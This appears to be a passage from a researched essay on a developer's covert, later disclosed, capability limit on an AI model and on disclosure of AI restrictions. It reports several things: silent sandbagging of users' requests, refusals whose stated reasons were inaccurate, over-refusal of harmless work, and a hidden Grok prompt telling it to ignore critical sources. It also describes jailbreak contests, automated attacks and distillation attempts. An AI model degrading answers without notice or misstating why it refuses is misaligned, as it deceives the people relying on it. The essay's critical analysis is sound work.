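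Anthropic and the security company Gray Swan also paid people to find jailbreaks. A public contest used Opus 4.8 with nearly the same safeguards as Fable 5. About 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours of work, produced two successes, both on simpler tasks. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks most or all hacking tasks. In a private contest on Fable 5 itself, none of the 2,000 submissions succeeded. Anthropic's automated attacker completed 5% of its tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 and 73% on Opus 4.7 with their usual safeguards.

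Trajectory Labs, one of several outside firms that mostly tested the Opus 4.8 variant, produced the result most relevant to the argument about silence. It spent about five days on boundary-point jailbreaking, the method the essay cites as a reason to hide a safeguard. It got some single answers and made limited progress on longer tasks, but found no universal jailbreak. Using a different approach, which took five days to adapt to the launch version, it did get the model to exploit a flaw in Firefox.

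So a safeguard can announce every block and still be hard to beat, but these tests do not show how much the announcements helped the attackers. In the Gray Swan contests, participants had no API access, so they could not heavily automate their attacks, and they could not rewind a conversation after a block. Knowing whether an attempt was blocked helps attackers most when they can do both.

In one real-world case, according to Anthropic, the Chinese lab Zhipu tried to extract Fable's hacking skills, gave up because of the cyber safeguards, and switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because its staff judged them less protected. The visible safeguard stopped a well-resourced lab, but a supporter of silent safeguards could reply that it also sent Zhipu straight to easier targets, whereas a hidden one might have left the lab training on poor answers for weeks.

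### The cost in harmless requests

Anthropic also claimed that a hidden safeguard can be more precise. A classifier typically gives each request a score and flags everything above a threshold t. If attackers learn from the notices how to reword their requests so that the scores drop by d, the developer has to lower the threshold to t − d to keep catching them. The classifier then also flags every harmless request that scores between t − d and t. AI development probably produces many such requests, since a student's training script can look like a small version of a frontier lab's.

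Anthropic predicted this result when it made the limit visible, saying that keeping the safeguard robust would "unfortunately mean more false positives" until it had improved the classifiers. In the revised section 1.5, Anthropic wrote that it had put robustness and coverage ahead of precision to launch sooner.

The size of the increase is unclear. Anthropic's 0.03% figure covered the hidden version and included both correct and mistaken flags. Mowshowitz guessed that Fable 5's safeguards together fired on about 5% of a typical user's queries, but biology and cybersecurity would account for much of that. He also argued that even a tenfold increase in flagged AI development work would do less damage than making people suspicious of every answer, though he used the tenfold figure only as an illustration. Anthropic later cited low volumes of false positives to justify charging for refusals in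 this category. Those volumes are encouraging, but they don't establish a false positive rate.

One reader of the essay was moved to Opus 4.8 while checking possibly faulty mathematics in a published machine-learning paper, which seems harmless. The answer was good, and the reader would not have noticed the switch without the message. This is one anecdote, and a switch to Opus 4.8 differs from a weakened Fable 5, but it fits both parts of Anthropic's case, that the visible version catches innocent work and that users can easily miss a hidden change.

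The advantage in precision may not last, however. People can report a mistaken block only if they see it, and Anthropic asked users for such reports to help tune its classifiers. Customers also could not check its claim that the hidden version made very few mistakes.

### Measuring what silence adds

Anthropic could test its claim with tools it already has. Its automated attacker can undo a step or start over whenever a safeguard blocks it. The company could run that attacker against two copies of Fable 5 with the same classifier and threshold, one that discloses each block and one that weakens the answer without notice. Teams of human experts with API access could run the same test.

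For its cyber tests, Anthropic chose tasks that weaker models could manage. To measure a limit on AI development, it would instead need tasks that a computer can score and on which the unrestricted Fable 5 clearly beats Opus 4.8, such as making a small training run faster. The test would measure the share of Fable 5's advantage that attackers recover after a given number of requests. Withholding the written policy from some teams would show how much security a developer loses by publishing it.

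If the silent copy took longer to beat, Anthropic could lower the visible copy's threshold until the two were equally hard to beat, then give both the same large sample of ordinary machine-learning requests. The drawback of telling users would be the additional harmless requests that the visible copy flagged. The case for silence would be very weak if that were one request in a thousand, but many researchers might prefer the hidden version if it were a third of all ordinary machine-learning work. Section 3.3 has no such comparison, and Anthropic's June statement gave the direction of the trade-off but no numbers.

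## The case for telling the user every time

Suppose Anthropic ran that comparison and found that the hidden safeguard was both harder to evade and less disruptive to harmless requests. Many of the company's critics would still object. They accept that a developer may restrict a model, even heavily, but only if the person affected can see when the restriction is applied. They argue that a secretly weakened answer deceives the person who receives it, that people who know about a restriction can get help elsewhere, and that users who see a classifier's mistakes will report them.

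Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, took roughly this position in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, published on the day of the release. He found the visible filters on biology and cybersecurity oversensitive but thought Anthropic was within its rights to use them. He called a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying him "categorically misaligned AI". He also asked why Anthropic hadn't used a classifier to downgrade AI research requests. Anthropic did more or less that within two days.

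### An answer that passes for full effort

When a company sells access to its best model and the model answers a question without qualification, a customer will normally take the answer as a real attempt. Under the original Fable 5 policy, that belief was false for flagged requests. Anthropic knew this and could have corrected it with one line of text, but left the line out because it expected the safeguard to work better if the customer couldn't see it. A bare refusal also withholds help, but it doesn't mislead the customer about what they have received.

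Anthropic asks its models to meet a higher standard in *Claude’s Constitution* (January 2026), a long statement of how the company wants Claude to behave, which it uses in training. If Claude helps with a task, in full or in part, it should either do its best or make clear where it is falling short. The alternative is "deceptively sandbagging", which means deliberately giving a worse answer "while implying that this is the best it can do". This use of "sandbagging" is wider than the one in evaluation research, since it covers everyday answers. Claude may keep its reasons to itself, but it should be open about not helping, as a "transparent conscientious objector".

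OpenAI's nearest rule is in the "Do not lie" section of its *Model Spec* (2025), the company's equivalent of the constitution. Under the October 2025 version, the model should not mislead people by "deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user’s understanding of the truth". It should also be forthright about its capabilities and actions, especially those that might surprise a reasonable user. Under a separate guideline on partial refusals, the model should normally explain briefly why it can't answer in full, then help as far as it safely can. In August 2026 OpenAI added a section titled "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026).

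The honesty argument is against silence without consent, and a policy that few customers will read is a poor way to get consent. A defender of the hidden limit can reply that Anthropic deceived nobody, because it had published the policy. Patients in a blinded drug trial don't know whether their pills are real, and few people would call that lying. But the doctors tell the patients about the placebo beforehand, the patients agree, and someone can look up the answer in an emergency. Anthropic disclosed its policy in one section of a system card, left it out of the launch post, and did not ask customers to agree to it. If it had asked them directly, say with a box to tick before using Fable 5 for machine learning, the honesty argument would be a good deal weaker.

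### Rules for the model, changes by the company

Both companies wrote these rules for a model to follow. Anthropic imposed Fable 5's limit from outside the model, and it is not obvious that a company breaks a rule addressed to Claude by interfering with Claude. *Notes on Inference Integrity*, from the research organisation Forethought, describes the limit as "plausibly" contrary to the constitution.

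Read literally, the clause applies when Claude decides to help and then intentionally does worse than it could. Whether Anthropic broke it would therefore depend on which of the methods in the system card it used:

- With a modified prompt, the added text might have told Claude to hold back and not mention it. Claude would then have been giving a worse answer knowingly, and Anthropic would have been instructing it to break the rule.
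- Added weights come from training. In the preface to the constitution, Anthropic states that it aims for all its other guidance and training to be consistent with the document. Training weights to make answers quietly worse is hard to square with that aim.
- A steering vector is neither guidance nor training. Claude might try as hard as it can with its activations pushed off course, having decided nothing and intended nothing.

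The promise should probably cover the third method as well as the first two, since the engineer with the stalled training run could get the same poor advice from any of them. The clause protects users from mistaking a weakened answer for a full one, and they can make that mistake no matter who weakened it. This reading seems better than the literal one, though Anthropic has some room to dispute it. Anthropic presents the constitution as a statement of intentions, warns that Claude may not always live up to them, and promises to be open about the gaps, for example in system cards. The Fable 5 system card did disclose the limit. But Anthropic wanted the limit to be hidden, so it isn't the kind of training shortfall the warning describes.

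Forethought warns that, under the literal reading, the same methods could make an honest model less honest on a sensitive question, or bias an impartial one towards a government, perhaps for a single group or person. The company's published document would stay the same. Forethought therefore suggests that companies apply their documents to the whole deployed system and prominently disclose any such intervention.

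Anthropic is stricter with its business customers than it was with itself. Its constitution lets "operators", the companies that build products on Claude, restrict what Claude will do. But whatever an operator instructs, Claude should by default be willing to tell users what it can't help with, so that they can look for help elsewhere. A bank that puts Claude in its app, for example, is not supposed to be able to prevent this. Anthropic's hidden limit denied its own customers the same information.

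OpenAI's rule has a different gap. "Do not lie" is a default that explicit instructions can override, including those OpenAI puts in a system message, so a hidden limit imposed that way would not break the rule. OpenAI separately promises, as a company, to provide further transparency when it significantly adapts the model's behaviour in ChatGPT and its other consumer products, for instance through system messages. Because this promise binds the company, it covers changes made from outside the model. But OpenAI does not promise to tell each user, and it only encourages businesses on its API to follow the same principle.

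OpenAI also approves of silence in one situation. In a Model Spec example, a user describes the steps for combining certain chemicals and asks whether the model knows of any applications, hoping to confirm that the result is a weapon. OpenAI wants the model to say it isn't aware of any, and calls this a lie of omission. A refusal would confirm the guess, and an attacker could piece together a secret from a series of refusals. OpenAI expects such prompts to be extremely rare, and otherwise prefers a refusal to a lie. This is an exception to telling the user every time, but it doesn't cover the Fable 5 limit, because refusing to debug a training run doesn't reveal how to fix it.

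### Getting help elsewhere

An engineer who knows that an answer is restricted can discount it, try a rival model or ask a colleague. Otherwise, the engineer may act on it, and a mistake in a run across several thousand chips can waste days of expensive computing.

Notices also help people who never receive one. If a developer marks every restricted answer, users can rely on an unmarked answer being a full one, but they learn very little from the absence of a notice if the developer marks only some. This is the main reason to require a notice every time rather than most of the time.

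The reaction in June showed how far doubt can spread without this assurance. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* describes conversations with many friends doing safety research. Almost none could tell whether their work would trigger the hidden limit, so they were extremely hesitant to use Fable 5. Lambert wrote that he could not trust the model for his own work. Anthropic had expected the limit to affect fewer than 0.1% of organisations, but anyone who avoided the model out of caution lost all use of it.

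Telling users also lets the intended targets go elsewhere, as Zhipu did when the cyber safeguards stopped it. A developer that wants to slow a careless rival has no reason to help it find a better adviser. The weight of this objection depends partly on how many of the weakened answers go to rivals.

### Who receives the weakened answers

Anthropic published one number that bears on this, its estimate that the hidden limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic. The other numbers in the following example are hypothetical. Suppose that 0.01% of all requests are true targets, meaning work the limit is supposed to hinder, and that the classifier catches 90% of them. Out of a million requests, the results would be:

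| Hypothetical example | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True targets | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless requests | 210 | 999,690 | 999,900 |
| All requests | 300 | 999,700 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier leads the safeguard to degrade 0.03% of all traffic. Harmless traffic makes up 70% of that (0.021% of all traffic), and true targets make up the rest (0.009%).

By one common measure this would still be an excellent classifier, since it wrongly flags only about one harmless request in 4,800. But harmless requests outnumber true targets by almost 10,000 to one, so the wrong flags would outnumber the correct ones. This makes Anthropic's claim that a hidden safeguard can have very few false positives ambiguous. Even if hardly any harmless requests set off the safeguard, most of the weakened answers could still go to people doing harmless work.

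More generally, if the classifier flags a share f of requests, a share b are true targets, and the classifier catches a fraction r of those, then:

harmless share of flagged requests = 1 − rb/f

The harmless share depends heavily on b, which outsiders don't know. With f at 0.03% and r at 90%, it is 10% if true targets are 0.03% of traffic, and 91% if they are 0.003%. Outsiders therefore can't tell from the total traffic affected whether a safeguard is precise or mostly affects harmless traffic.

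Notices would help fill in the missing numbers. If one in ten of the 210 harmless requests led to a complaint, the developer would learn of 21 mistakes for every million requests. If the limit were hidden, those users wouldn't know there was anything to complain about. Understanding AI could report the "What is protein?" mistake because the downgrade was visible. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* credits this kind of feedback with much of the improvement in Anthropic's classifiers over the past couple of years, but gives no figures. The essay also raises the possibility that a silent safeguard could grow broader while users assumed the model had become worse.

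Complaints have their own biases. Some would come from true targets pretending to be innocent, and nobody reports the ten targets the classifier missed, so complaints alone push a developer towards a looser safeguard. Anthropic's staff could also review a sample of flagged requests without telling anyone, but they would often have to guess what the work was for, which the user knows.

### Switched models and late announcements

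OpenAI has also changed what users receive with little or late notice. By early October 2025, it was routing sensitive parts of ChatGPT conversations, such as those showing acute distress, to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. In its release note of 3 October, OpenAI cited an earlier blog post about the practice and said it was now sending these parts to the newly updated GPT-5 Instant for people who had selected the automatic mode or a non-reasoning model. ChatGPT would continue to tell users which model was active "when asked".

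OpenAI's stated aim was to support people in distress better, so unlike the Fable 5 limit, this was not meant to lower quality. But a user could still choose one model and receive another, and would have to suspect a switch before asking about it, which is a lot to expect of someone in acute distress.

In a second case, on 10 January 2026, OpenAI lowered the Standard and Light thinking times for GPT-5.2 Thinking because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. It also mistakenly lowered the Extended setting, which people choose when they want more reasoning. OpenAI did not mention either change in its release notes until 4 February, 25 days later, when it restored Extended.

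The loss on Extended was an accident, so it wasn't covert degradation. The cut to Standard was deliberate, but whether it made answers worse depends on how a user values speed against depth. Neither change involved a restricted topic. Still, these users had the same problem as the engineer, because the developer changed the service without changing the name on the screen. If ChatGPT had shown the thinking time allotted to each answer, someone using Extended might have caught OpenAI's mistake in January.

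### How models explain their refusals

A message doesn't help much if it is wrong, and models often explain their own refusals badly. *Won't vs. Can't*, which discusses research at Anthropic, describes an early example. Claude 3 Sonnet could draw pictures out of text characters, but it often claimed it couldn't when the subject seemed harmful, which left users who believed it misinformed about the model.

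More recent evidence comes from *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) by the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post. In March 2026 the Board tested ten models from six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with seven requests about political leaders and institutions. It chose five places that actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). Each model received each request five times for each of four targets per place. Of the 14,000 requests in total, 13,524 produced usable responses. The researchers sent them in English from Australia, through an API, with the cloud providers' extra content filters turned off.

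Two of the seven requests, a protest flyer and a satirical limerick, were for critical material. On average the models refused 14% of these for the permissive places and 34% for the restrictive ones. The Oversight Board could not determine whether developers had intended the difference. It could have come from the training data, later training, deliberate restrictions or a mixture of these.

Some refusals came with no reason, and others vaguely mentioned sensitivity or safety. Some stated reasons were inconsistent with what the same model did elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused four out of five requests for a flyer against President Erdoğan of Turkey, once explaining that its rule "applies to any political figure, regardless of country". But it wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. Gemini 3 Pro gave a similar explanation when it refused flyers against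 Xi Jinping, but it too wrote every flyer against Trump and Charles.

The Board's evidence about explanations consists of examples, so the study doesn't establish how often models mislead people about their reasons. It tested the underlying models, all of which predate Fable 5, rather than the consumer apps. But it does show that a refusal in plain language can leave the user worse informed if it gives a misleading reason than if it gives none. The researchers also counted as refusals some replies that were harder to recognise, including supposedly satirical poems that contained no criticism. A user might have taken these for bad poems.

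The software that applies a restriction should write the notice wherever possible. A safeguard classifier's system can record which category was triggered and which model took over, while a model asked to explain itself may give a plausible but inaccurate answer.

### What a notice should contain

The Oversight Board wants companies to tell users when law, company policy or government pressure has led to a refusal or influenced an answer, and to identify the restriction and the jurisdiction. It had earlier persuaded Meta to tell people why it had removed their posts, including when a government had asked for the removal. Adapted to limits like Fable 5's, an adequate notice would state:

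- that the developer restricted this answer, so that the user doesn't mistake "won't" for "can't"
- what the user received instead, whether a refusal, a weakened answer or an answer from another model, which the notice should name
- the category of restriction, with a link to the policy and to any law or government demand behind it
- how to report a mistake

The notice should come with the answer, in a form that software can read, and it should appear again on every later answer that the restriction affects. The visible version of the Fable 5 limit mostly meets this standard, but its API can omit the switch marker on follow-up answers. The developer doesn't have to reveal which words triggered the classifier or how close the request came to the threshold, and even the constitution allows Claude to keep its reasons private.

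People may stop reading notices that appear constantly. OpenAI's Model Spec similarly warns that agents that ask for confirmation too often could teach users to confirm automatically. At 0.03% of traffic, notices would be rare, appearing on about one request in 3,300 on average, although the affected organisations would see far more. A biology student using Fable 5 at launch would have seen them all the time. A small label naming the model would be less tiring than a warning. Hiding the notices would not fix the student's main problem, which would be a classifier that catches harmless questions.

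Attackers are harder to deal with, because they can learn from even the shortest notice whether an attempt triggered the safeguard. A developer could delay notices by a day and tell all its customers about the delay, so that nobody assumes a recent answer without a notice is at full strength. Attackers could still make many attempts at once, but if they needed the results of one round to design the next, they would have to wait a day between rounds, unless they could recognise a weakened answer on their own. With that wait, a hundred rounds would take more than three months. The engineer might lose a day to bad advice about the stalled training run, but would know by the next morning to stop relying on it.

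## The case that purpose matters more than disclosure

Once notified, the engineer knows to stop relying on the answer, but the training run is still stalled. Meanwhile, Anthropic's own researchers use Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to automate much of their work on new models. Some critics object to this difference in treatment as much as to the lack of disclosure. They think a developer can tell everyone affected about a restriction and still have no good reason to impose it.

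In an extreme case, purpose clearly matters more than disclosure. Suppose the owner of a chatbot company runs for office, and under every answer about the election the company prints, "We have left out criticism of our owner." The company deceives nobody, and readers can look elsewhere. But it is protecting one powerful person with a tool that millions of people rely on, and the label doesn't justify that. The purpose of the Fable 5 limit is much harder to judge.

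### Objections to the limit itself

Jeremy Howard, who heads the non-profit research group fast.ai, argued that Anthropic had restricted the wrong people. In a thread that Willison (2026) reproduced, Howard proposed that the lab with the top-ranked model should agree not to use it for frontier AI work, while everyone else gets access. "By definition, this means the frontier doesn't advance," he wrote, and no lab gains a dangerous amount of power over the others. He argued that if the company with the best model wants to slow AI's self-improvement, it should start by restricting its own staff, though he doesn't want to slow it himself.

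"By definition" is too strong, because a rival with access to the top model could use it to build a better one, which would move the frontier. The leader could also keep working with its second-best model. Howard's rule would probably narrow the gap between labs, but it might not slow the fastest one much. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* describes an essay in which Anthropic favoured having the option of a worldwide slowdown but ruled out pausing alone, because the "least cautious" developers could then catch up. That reasoning explains why Anthropic goes on using its own model, but not why a careful university group can't use it.

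Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, was concerned about research outside the AI industry. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes his parody, in which the model tells someone using AI to study Alzheimer's disease that it is "becoming a bit dumb" about the AI part. Neyshabur thinks that concentrating these abilities in a few companies slows science and is bad for humanity overall. How widely his example applies depends on how much ordinary research the classifier catches, which outsiders don't know.

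Nathan Lambert first responded in Interconnects that Anthropic had mixed reasonable safety policies with "quietly rolled-out market entrenchment tactics". After the company made the limit visible, he wrote in *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers* that science cannot advance inside one company because it depends on many independent people testing one another's ideas. He wanted Anthropic to give academics and non-profit researchers access without the safeguards. A reader replied that the classifier had flagged a question about why so little work had followed a niche 2012 paper on reinforcement learning, which has little to do with building a frontier model.

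But Lambert only partly supports the view that purpose matters more than disclosure. He had expected Anthropic to restrict AI research eventually, and he wrote that the silence reduced his trust in the company more than a restriction would have. Once he could test whether the model was restricting him, he found the situation worse than full access but easy enough to work with.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that the "secret sabotage" policy greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety was "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". He was worried that people would now find this accusation easier to believe, including when a company restricts something for good reason, but he did not accuse Anthropic of monopolistic motives himself. Later that month he announced that he was joining OpenAI, according to Page, a writer at The Free Press. That gives readers some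 reason to check his argument, though it doesn't refute it.

Simon Willison welcomed the end of the hidden limit but added that it would be much better to drop this category of refusals entirely. Even a clearly worded notice would presumably not satisfy him.

### How a restriction can widen a lead

Behind several of these objections is an argument about power. If the best model is also the best tool for building the next one, a company that keeps this use for itself can turn a small lead into a large one. Suppose that AI assistance multiplies the leading company's research pace by *a* and an outsider's by *b*. Every calendar year, the leader gains:

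growth in lead = *a* − *b* years of ordinary research

Anthropic put its multiplier at 1.88 for Fable 5.2. If an outsider with an older model managed 1.5, a figure chosen for illustration, Anthropic's lead would grow by about four and a half months a year. Anthropic would then build a better model sooner, which would raise its multiplier, *a*, again. A restriction on outsiders holds down their multiplier, *b*.

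How low it keeps *b* depends on what else outsiders can use. Dianne Na Penn, who manages products at Anthropic, told Goldman that Fable 5 performed 10 to 20 points better than Opus 4.8 or other frontier models. She didn't say on which tests, but a gap of that size suggests outsiders had no full substitute at release. A large rival such as OpenAI has strong models of its own, including unreleased ones. If that rival's multiplier were 1.8, Anthropic would gain only about a month a year.

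The restriction therefore hinders people without their own frontier model most, such as Lambert's academics or a start-up. That makes it a poor way for Anthropic to pull ahead of OpenAI, but it could still help keep frontier research inside the few companies already doing it. In August, Willison (2026) quoted an open letter warning that reliance on a few closed models weakens competition and creates single points of failure.

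### The ban on competing products

Critics can find some of their best evidence that the purpose was partly commercial in Anthropic's contracts. The *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), which cover the Claude apps and individual subscriptions, prohibit customers from using these services, or helping anyone else use them, "to develop any products or services that compete with our Services". This includes developing or training "any artificial intelligence or machine learning algorithms or models".

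The scope of that addition is unclear. The more sensible reading is that it covers only models that compete with Claude, but the word "any", read literally, could also cover a student who uses Claude to train a program that distinguishes oak leaves from maple leaves.

Businesses and programmers using the API agree to separate commercial terms. In a copy held by a software reseller, Anthropic forbids customers to use the service to build a competing product, "including to train competing AI models". The student isn't building a competing product, so this rule doesn't apply to them. One version of OpenAI's terms is narrower, forbidding only the use of output "to develop models that compete with OpenAI". A company could build a rival coding tool under that rule, but not under Anthropic's.

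None of these clauses depends on whether the rival product is dangerous. Anthropic's covers a harmless rival product as well as a rival frontier model, and it makes no exception for developers with excellent safeguards. By justifying the hidden limit partly as a way to enforce its terms, Anthropic tied a safety measure to a rule that protects its business.

However, the limit was much narrower than the clause, which counts in Anthropic's favour. It covered frontier language models but not most of the products that compete with Claude. A company that cared only about this year's sales would probably have restricted rival coding tools first.

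Anthropic has also enforced the ban openly, against two companies that knew they had lost access. In August 2025 it revoked OpenAI's access to the Claude API because OpenAI's engineers had been using Claude Code before the launch of GPT-5. Crouse (2025) reports in *Claude API Controversy* that OpenAI defended this as testing, not training. In January 2026 Anthropic cut off developers at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company (The Pragmatic Engineer, *Did capacity shortages turn Anthropic hostile to devs?*).

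### Mowshowitz's defence

Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's reasons were legitimate and its serious mistake was not telling users. He accepts that the company may have been protecting its business as well as worrying about less careful developers. He thinks this makes little difference, because a company may reasonably stop customers from using its best product to build a competitor.

He also compares Fable 5 with what customers would otherwise have had. Anthropic was not going to offer the public Mythos 5 without safeguards, so he thinks the realistic alternative to Fable 5 was Opus 4.8 for everything. Under the visible policy, the engineer gets Opus 4.8 for the stalled training run and Fable 5 for most other work, and so loses nothing compared with that alternative.

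This answers the engineer's complaint well, but it is a weaker answer to the argument about power, which concerns the gap between Anthropic and everyone else. That gap would be just as wide if Anthropic had released nothing and used the model privately, as labs routinely do before a release. Critics who object to the gap should therefore also object to private use. Howard's rule covers private use, at least by the leading lab. Dropping the refusals, as Willison wants, would not address it, and could leave outsiders with less if Anthropic had to choose between unrestricted release and no release.

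Mowshowitz concedes some tension in Anthropic's position. The company judged that Mythos 5 fell short of its safety policy's threshold for accelerating AI research, yet thought the model would be useful enough to rivals that it should be restricted. Both judgments can be true because the threshold is very high. But a company that treats a capability as dangerous for others to have should expect questions about its own use of it.

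### Grok, Windsurf and Chinese law

In February 2025, users of xAI's chatbot Grok found that its system prompt, the standing text a model receives before a user's question, instructed it to ignore all sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said that an employee had made the change without asking anyone, that Musk was not involved, and that the company reversed it as soon as people pointed it out (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*).

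Babuschkin also said that xAI kept its prompts open for users to see. The Decoder's *X chatbot Grok 3 rebels against Musk and Trump* (2025) reports that the prompt contained an instruction never to display it, which Babuschkin described as a way to keep it from appearing in answers by accident. xAI had not announced the change, and someone who asked Grok about misinformation was not told that it was leaving sources out. But the objection to the change's purpose would have been just as strong if xAI had announced it, and even Babuschkin called the change "obviously not in line with our values".

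Anthropic's treatment of Windsurf, which makes a coding tool, was openly commercial. In June 2025, Anthropic cut off nearly all the Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet capacity it sold directly to Windsurf. In a statement to users, *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), now on the site of its later owner, Cognition, Windsurf complained that it had received less than a week's notice and said it had always been willing to pay. Users on the free plan lost direct access, although anyone with their own Anthropic API key could still use Claude inside Windsurf.

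Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, soon said publicly that the main reason for the decision was reports that OpenAI was buying Windsurf. It would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI", he said. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025) reports that he also cited a shortage of computing power. Later events fit the main reason. The sale to OpenAI fell through, Cognition bought Windsurf in July, and by 16 July all paying users had direct access to the newer Claude Sonnet 4. One can think Anthropic treated Windsurf harshly, but it made its reasons known.

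In China, the state decides what purpose a model's limits serve. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public in mainland China to uphold "core socialist values". They prohibit content that incites people to overthrow the government or damages the country's image. A 2024 technical standard requires developers to keep at least 500 questions that their model should refuse and another 500 that it should answer, including some about China's political system and history. In testing, the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions from the first set and no more than 5% from the second, so a model that refused everything political would fail.

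Anyone can read these rules, but developers give their lists of blocked keywords and test questions to the regulator, not the public. Users may learn even less. When DeepSeek's chatbot became popular worldwide in January 2025, it told people who asked about the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square that the subject was beyond its current scope, without mentioning the law.

| Case | Who knew what | Main beneficiary | Outcome |
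|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5's visible limit | The public has a policy; affected users get a notice | Disputed | Still in place |
| Grok's instruction | Only people who looked at the prompt | Musk and Trump | xAI removed it after users objected |
| Windsurf's access | Windsurf had a few days' notice and told its users; Kaplan then gave the reason | Anthropic | Direct access returned under a new owner |
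| Chinese topic rules | The public has the general rules; the regulator has the detailed lists | The Chinese government | Still in place |

### Judging mixed motives

Anthropic may sincerely fear careless competitors and also be glad to hold them back. Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* argues that outsiders cannot know which motive is at work, and that it shouldn't matter. The article focuses instead on who gets to make such decisions, while acknowledging that forcing a company to sell to its competitors also has drawbacks. But the reason for a decision still has to be judged, whoever makes it. A public authority made the decision behind the Chinese rules, and its purpose is still objectionable.

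Outsiders can compare a stated reason with the restriction's scope, which takes no mind-reading. Anthropic has given several reasons, and they point to different people:

- If it mainly fears developers with weak safeguards, it should be willing to exempt developers with strong ones.
- If it fears foreign adversaries, an American university that proves its identity should get through.
- If it wants to slow the whole field, it should limit its own researchers as well.
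- If it is protecting its business, it has reason to refuse every serious competitor, however careful.

In June the limit made no such exceptions and didn't apply to Anthropic's own research. That fits the commercial explanation best, but it isn't strong evidence, because checking who customers are takes time and the resellers behind the distillation campaigns had shown how easily accounts change hands. Lambert's proposal of access for vetted researchers would be a better test. The commercial explanation would be much weaker if Anthropic adopted the proposal, and stronger if it refused for a long time without a security reason. The training limit on Fable 5.2 raises a similar question, since it restrains Anthropic's researchers only if they don't keep a stronger version for themselves.

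Disclosure makes such comparisons possible and lets people respond. A customer can leave, a rival can advertise a model without the restriction, and a regulator can demand the records. In June, Anthropic's critics got the company to disclose the restriction but not to lift it. Xi Jinping's critics inside China are in a far worse position, because the rules they might want to contest also restrict what they can say about those rules.

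People who have an alternative can also contest a restriction more easily. The Guardian's *Anthropic’s Fable and the State of AI* (2026) calls for a "public option", with public money for open-source models whose origins and biases anyone can examine. With a good enough public model, the engineer could fix the training run without settling what Anthropic's motives were, and so could the careless developers Anthropic says it is worried about.

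## The case for inspection by outsiders

Nearly everything the public knows about Fable 5's hidden limit comes from Anthropic, including the topics it covered, the share of traffic it affected and its withdrawal. After the change in June, users could see some AI development requests fall back to Opus 4.8. Anthropic had very probably also stopped weakening Fable 5's own answers, but users had no good way to check.

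Supporters of outside inspection argue that policies and notices both require users to trust the company. A company can leave a restriction out of its policy, or weaken an answer without attaching the notice it promised. Supporters therefore want someone who doesn't work for the company to examine the system and report what it does. An inspector can also learn exactly when a safeguard triggers without revealing this to people trying to get around it, as a notice could.

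### What a model spec leaves out

A model spec describes the behaviour a company aims for when it trains a model. Forethought pointed out, in discussing the hidden limit, that a runtime change can alter the product for a few users without any change to the spec.

Such changes are also much easier to hide than changes to what the company trains for. Forethought also expects outside pressure. Governments have pressured social media companies to hide or promote certain kinds of speech, and they could pressure AI companies that have already built the tools for altering answers.

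Forethought first proposes that companies pledge not to use undisclosed changes that apply only under certain conditions and that degrade or alter a model's answers as it produces them. Anthropic's Fable 5 limit would not have broken such a pledge, because Anthropic had disclosed it. Forethought therefore wants the pledge to require prominent disclosure, which would rule out announcing a change only in an obscure section of a system card.

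The second proposal is for a company to publish a separate "system spec" describing how the whole system behaves, instead of extending its model spec to the deployed product. For Fable 5, the system spec would presumably list the classifiers, what each one does in the apps and through the API, and any way Anthropic alters answers at runtime. If Anthropic had been required to describe the hidden limit in such a document next to its rule on sandbagging, somebody would probably have noticed the conflict before the release.

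A pledge also gives employees something to hold the company to. Forethought thinks blowing the whistle on a hidden runtime change should be as reasonable as reporting a violation of the model spec. Whistleblowing is most useful when many people know about the change. If only three engineers know about a setting that affects one customer, each can expect to be a suspect once the setting becomes public. Forethought calls the protection from such pledges "rather weak" and thinks third-party verification should eventually replace them.

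### What an inspector could see

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators frequently get limited access to the model, limited information and little time. Each further level of access lets an inspector looking for a hidden limit answer a different question.

An inspector with only the public product can see no more than any other customer. Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that an auditor who can only send inputs and read outputs can't study a system's components separately. A poor answer might come from the model, an altered prompt or a steering vector. Rare limits are also hard to detect. If a limit affects 0.03% of traffic, an inspector who sends requests resembling ordinary traffic needs about 10,000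 of them for a 95% chance of triggering it even once, and won't know which request did it. An inspector who suspects a particular topic can concentrate on it, and statistical tests may then help. But they won't reveal a restriction on one university's account, because the inspector's own account will be unaffected.

An inspector can compare a model with a version that lacks the safeguards. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, so an inspector could ask both the engineer's question about the stalled training run many times. A consistent difference between their answers would have to come from something Anthropic had added to one of them after training. The inspector would need to be sure that the comparison version was unrestricted. The method would also miss any limit in the weights, since both models would share it. Finding such a limit would require an earlier version of the model,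 such as the one METR tested before the release of Fable 5.2.

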